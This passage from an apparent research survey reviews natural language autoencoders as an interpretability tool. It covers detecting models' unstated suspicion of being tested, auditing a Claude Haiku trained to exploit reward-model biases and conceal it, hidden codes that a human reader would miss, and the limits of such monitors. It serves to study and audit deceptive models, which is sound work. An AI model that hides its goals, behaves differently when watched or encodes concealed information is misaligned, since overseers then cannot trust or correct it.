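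The Qwen NLA explained 70% of the variance with at most 150 tokens, or about 220 bits by the same estimate. Encoding Gaussian data with equal variance in each of Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would take about 3,100 bits for the same score. The reconstructor must therefore rely heavily on regularities it has learned, such as how activations usually look for a given topic and last word.

### What the explanations preserve

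Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they knew what information the activation should contain. The tests include classifying text, inferring a user's traits, and telling whether a model held back in an answer for ethical reasons. In another test, a symbol marks either the correct option or a wrong one in each of about 30 multiple-choice questions, and the explanation has to reveal which.

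Scores on all five tests rose during training for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, though some gains were small, such as the Opus NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on classification. The Opus NLA explained less variance than the other two throughout training but did best on four of the five tests. The models and training budgets differed, so this doesn't show that explaining less variance is better. As with SAEs, though, variance explained is a poor way to compare NLAs across models.

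The reconstruction score can mislead even for a single model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them at intervals during training. Every score rose at first. After about 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, explanations became less likely to reveal the technique behind a mathematical answer or the period in which a book was written, although reconstruction kept improving. One possible reason is that training replaced this information with details that reduce squared error more.

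A model could do well on the five Anthropic tests by reading the original text, without the activations. Bazzani and Mossing therefore looked for information that Qwen couldn't report from the text. They asked it for a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. With nearly all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from explanations of a few of its own activations than from the text. This is good evidence that the code preserves some information the model has but doesn't readily report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger reader might not need the explanations for these questions.

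An auditor's choice of token positions also matters. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The explanations named the word at only 14% to 27% of token positions.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

Developers test models in simulated situations to see whether they behave dangerously. If a model recognizes the simulation, its good behavior may not carry over to real use. To look for unstated suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and generated an explanation for each token. A grading model flagged the transcript if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

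Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) and the full paper give these figures:

| Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

Ten of the 16 evaluations had more than 5% of transcripts flagged, and in seven of those ten Opus never mentioned a test in its output. The controls matter more than the absolute figures, because a single explanation is enough to flag a transcript. If tokens were independent, references to a test in 0.6% of explanations would flag 26% of transcripts. The Claude Code control is small, and its 2 flagged transcripts out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. However, both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations, so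 it makes sense that the explanations mentioned evaluations.

The researchers also tried to change the model's suspicion directly. They computed the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations as it worked. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the difference raised the share flagged and subtracting it lowered the share. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within noise.

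Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the activations may represent something else that differs between tests and real use, such as how artificial the prompt is. Realism edits can't rule this out, because they also change how artificial the prompt is. The steering result is harder to explain this way, since the added vector came from an explicit statement about testing. But it mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect the idea of a test when someone inserts it, and a model can represent that idea without believing it is being tested.

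The method also misses some suspicion that Opus states outright. In a scenario that gives Opus a chance to blackmail an engineer, Opus stated its suspicion more often than the explanations showed it. Only fifty tokens were sampled from a response thousands of tokens long, but even explanations for tokens next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it. An unflagged transcript is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

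### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

The audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is close to the planted-concept test suggested earlier. They audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

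AI agents interviewed this model and had to find the common cause of its odd habits. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The researchers had trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text, without the invented documents.

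However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. It may have supplied the connection from its own weights when the activation contained only a hint. That would still help an auditor, but it wouldn't show that the activation contained the whole explanation. The results also depended on the layer, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. And because agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

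Anthropic has also used NLAs to investigate problems that researchers had not deliberately introduced. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian long before the answer began. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In this case, the explanations only had to suggest where to look, and the training data confirmed the suggestion.

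### Accurate themes and false details

NLA explanations often identify the right subject but include made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

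Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could help separate true claims from false ones by deleting individual claims and measuring how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, the error rose more when they deleted true claims than when they deleted false ones, and more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to use for judging single claims. Repetition was a more practical guide, since claims that also appeared in the explanations for nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined steadily.

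In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The test isn't very sensitive, so the real share is probably higher. Dingeto also found that probes recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general subject. Many of the details in the explanations may therefore be missing from the activations and added by the verbalizer.

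The study of Qwen2.5-7B's robustness shows that the score depends little on truth. It trained one NLA normally and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained after summaries | Variance explained at the end | Accurate claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 61% | 70% | 7.6% |
| False | 33% | 68% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction but hardly made the false explanations more accurate. In the normal run, it reduced the accuracy of claims from 21% to 7.6%. It did remove useless text. When the researchers added to every summary a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 rounds.

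A few accurate words may be enough for a good reconstruction. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token still explained 67% of the variance. The model was small and had little training data, and its claims were far less accurate than those of the Opus NLA, so the numbers may not carry over to Claude. But Anthropic uses the same training objective, so the weakness in that objective still applies.

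Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalized false ones during a short final stage of training, which made claims about the text substantially more accurate. Applying the reward throughout training made the explanations vague, presumably because a vague claim is harder to get wrong. The judge that scores the claims can check only those about the text, so the reward doesn't directly improve claims about what the model is planning or why.

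### Whether readable text hides another code

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which word choice or paragraph order carries information that a human reader would miss. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, and this difference didn't grow during training. Summarizing the explanations or removing their contradictions made reconstruction much worse, but those changes also remove ordinary content.

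These tests are good evidence against a code based on exact wording, but they can't detect one based on the claims themselves, because a false claim that the reconstructor has learned to interpret survives translation. Dingeto found such codes in small artificial models. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. A second reconstructor, trained separately, could use the true statements but mostly not the coded ones. Running a separately trained reconstructor on Claude's explanations would therefore be a stronger test than paraphrasing them.

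Furuichi and Tan (2026), in *Pixel Auto-Encoder*, study the same problem with pictures. They turn each activation of a small language model into a 32 × 32 pixel image in 32 colors, which can hold 5,120 bits, and rebuild the activation from the image. During training, they push the images to resemble pictures of 1,613 concepts. Identifying one of these pictures takes only about 11 bits, so the image has room for information that a person wouldn't see.

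Making the images recognizable raised the reconstruction error from 0.144 to 0.303. The error was highest where the pressure to match a picture was strongest. Among the most recognizable images, changing 1% of the pixels to random colors barely altered their resemblance to the target picture but doubled the divergence from the original model's predictions. Some of this increase could be due to fragility, since random colors may produce images unlike any in the decoder's training data. Still, two images that look the same to a person can have very different effects on the model.

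The visible picture also had some effect. Replacing an image with the picture of another concept put that concept's name among the model's ten most likely next words in 37 of 72 trials. So a code can influence the model through its readable meaning and still carry other information that nobody reads. Text leaves less room for such information than pixels do, and Anthropic's paraphrase tests limit it further, but neither rules it out.

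### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld's main objection would apply even if there were no hidden code. They argue that reconstruction requires a text to identify an activation, whereas an explanation has to describe what the activation does. In their example, an explanation describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to rebuild the activation, the claim about softening bad news could be false without affecting the reconstruction score.

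A simple example shows that they are right about the training objective. Suppose a verbalizer writes "cats" whenever the activation is about dogs, and "dogs" whenever it is about cats. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap and do just as well. More generally, if f replaces each text with a different one and never gives two texts the same replacement, a reconstructor that first undoes f has exactly the same error:

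$$\mathrm{AR}\big(f^{-1}(f(z))\big)=\mathrm{AR}(z).$$

The meaning of the words therefore has to come from the starting summaries, the penalty and what both copies have already learned about English, because reconstruction error can't determine it.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the objection using a reconstructor as the judge. For each of 40 conversations, the judge chose between the activation's own explanation and each of eight explanations of other activations. It chose the activation's own explanation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim changed, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is hard to distinguish from chance. But Denamganaï assumes that the original explanation is true. These explanations contain many false claims, so some of the changes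 may have replaced one false claim with another, leaving the judge no basis for choosing between them.

Anthropic's steering experiments are the best evidence on the other side. In one, Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentions "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the explanation to mouse words, rebuilt both versions, and added the difference to the original activation:

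$$h'=h+\alpha\|h\|\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},\qquad \Delta=\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})-\mathrm{AR}(z).$$

Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, Opus stopped using "rabbit", and the steering succeeded about half the time. The most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

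The rhyme result might mean only that the added vector makes the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the explanation to describe even numbers as penalized. The resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did, although the edit didn't name any number. But the setup was fragile, and the original behavior didn't appear in the public version of the model.

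Šekrst and Geld respond that the vector may work like an added instruction, in which case its effect wouldn't show that the original activation was a belief about rewards. They also point out that the evidence in these experiments came from the model's behavior, not the reconstruction score. Both points are fair, but the experiments show that some words in the explanations correspond to directions that affect the model roughly as those words suggest. That makes a systematic swap of meanings unlikely, at least for the words tested, but it isn't evidence for the other claims in the same explanation.

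Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations support the kind of causal claim that Šekrst and Geld have in mind. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When it answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the explanation whether the mark had influenced Qwen. Scores stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suspect that a single activation contains little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, nobody could reliably answer this kind of question from a description of that activation.

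Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA reports separate claims that identify an activation from claims about its role, test some of the role claims by intervention, and state how often the checkable claims are false. They worry that independent checks are unavailable for hidden goals and deception. This is too pessimistic, because the steering check they recommend needs no record of what the model believes. If Opus is described in an explanation as thinking it is being tested, an experimenter can edit the explanation to describe a real user, steer with the difference between the two reconstructed activations, and see whether Opus behaves differently. A change would show that the direction affects Opus's behavior, but not whether Opus holds a belief.

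### Describing the difference between two models

Auditors often want to know what fine-tuning changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) subtracts the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and uses an existing verbalizer to describe the difference. This works only if the verbalizer handles sums and differences sensibly, so the paper first tests it on analogies such as king − man + woman. At the most informative position, the explanations named the expected answer 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. This is further evidence that the words correspond systematically to directions in the activation.

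The method recovered the secret word in most cases from models trained to conceal one. The clearest signal often came from positions before the user's message, so an auditor wouldn't need to find a prompt that triggers the behavior. Subtracting one activation from the other helps because it removes most of what they share, so the text can describe what changed.

The method did less well on broader changes. Three models had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. An agent using the NLA scored an average of 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5 for identifying what the training had changed. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80, while agents using two other ways of reading activation differences scored 3.18 and 3.55. The NLA's explanations usually began with the genre and format of the text, mentioned the subject of the training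 only in passing, and rarely led the agent to the misalignment.
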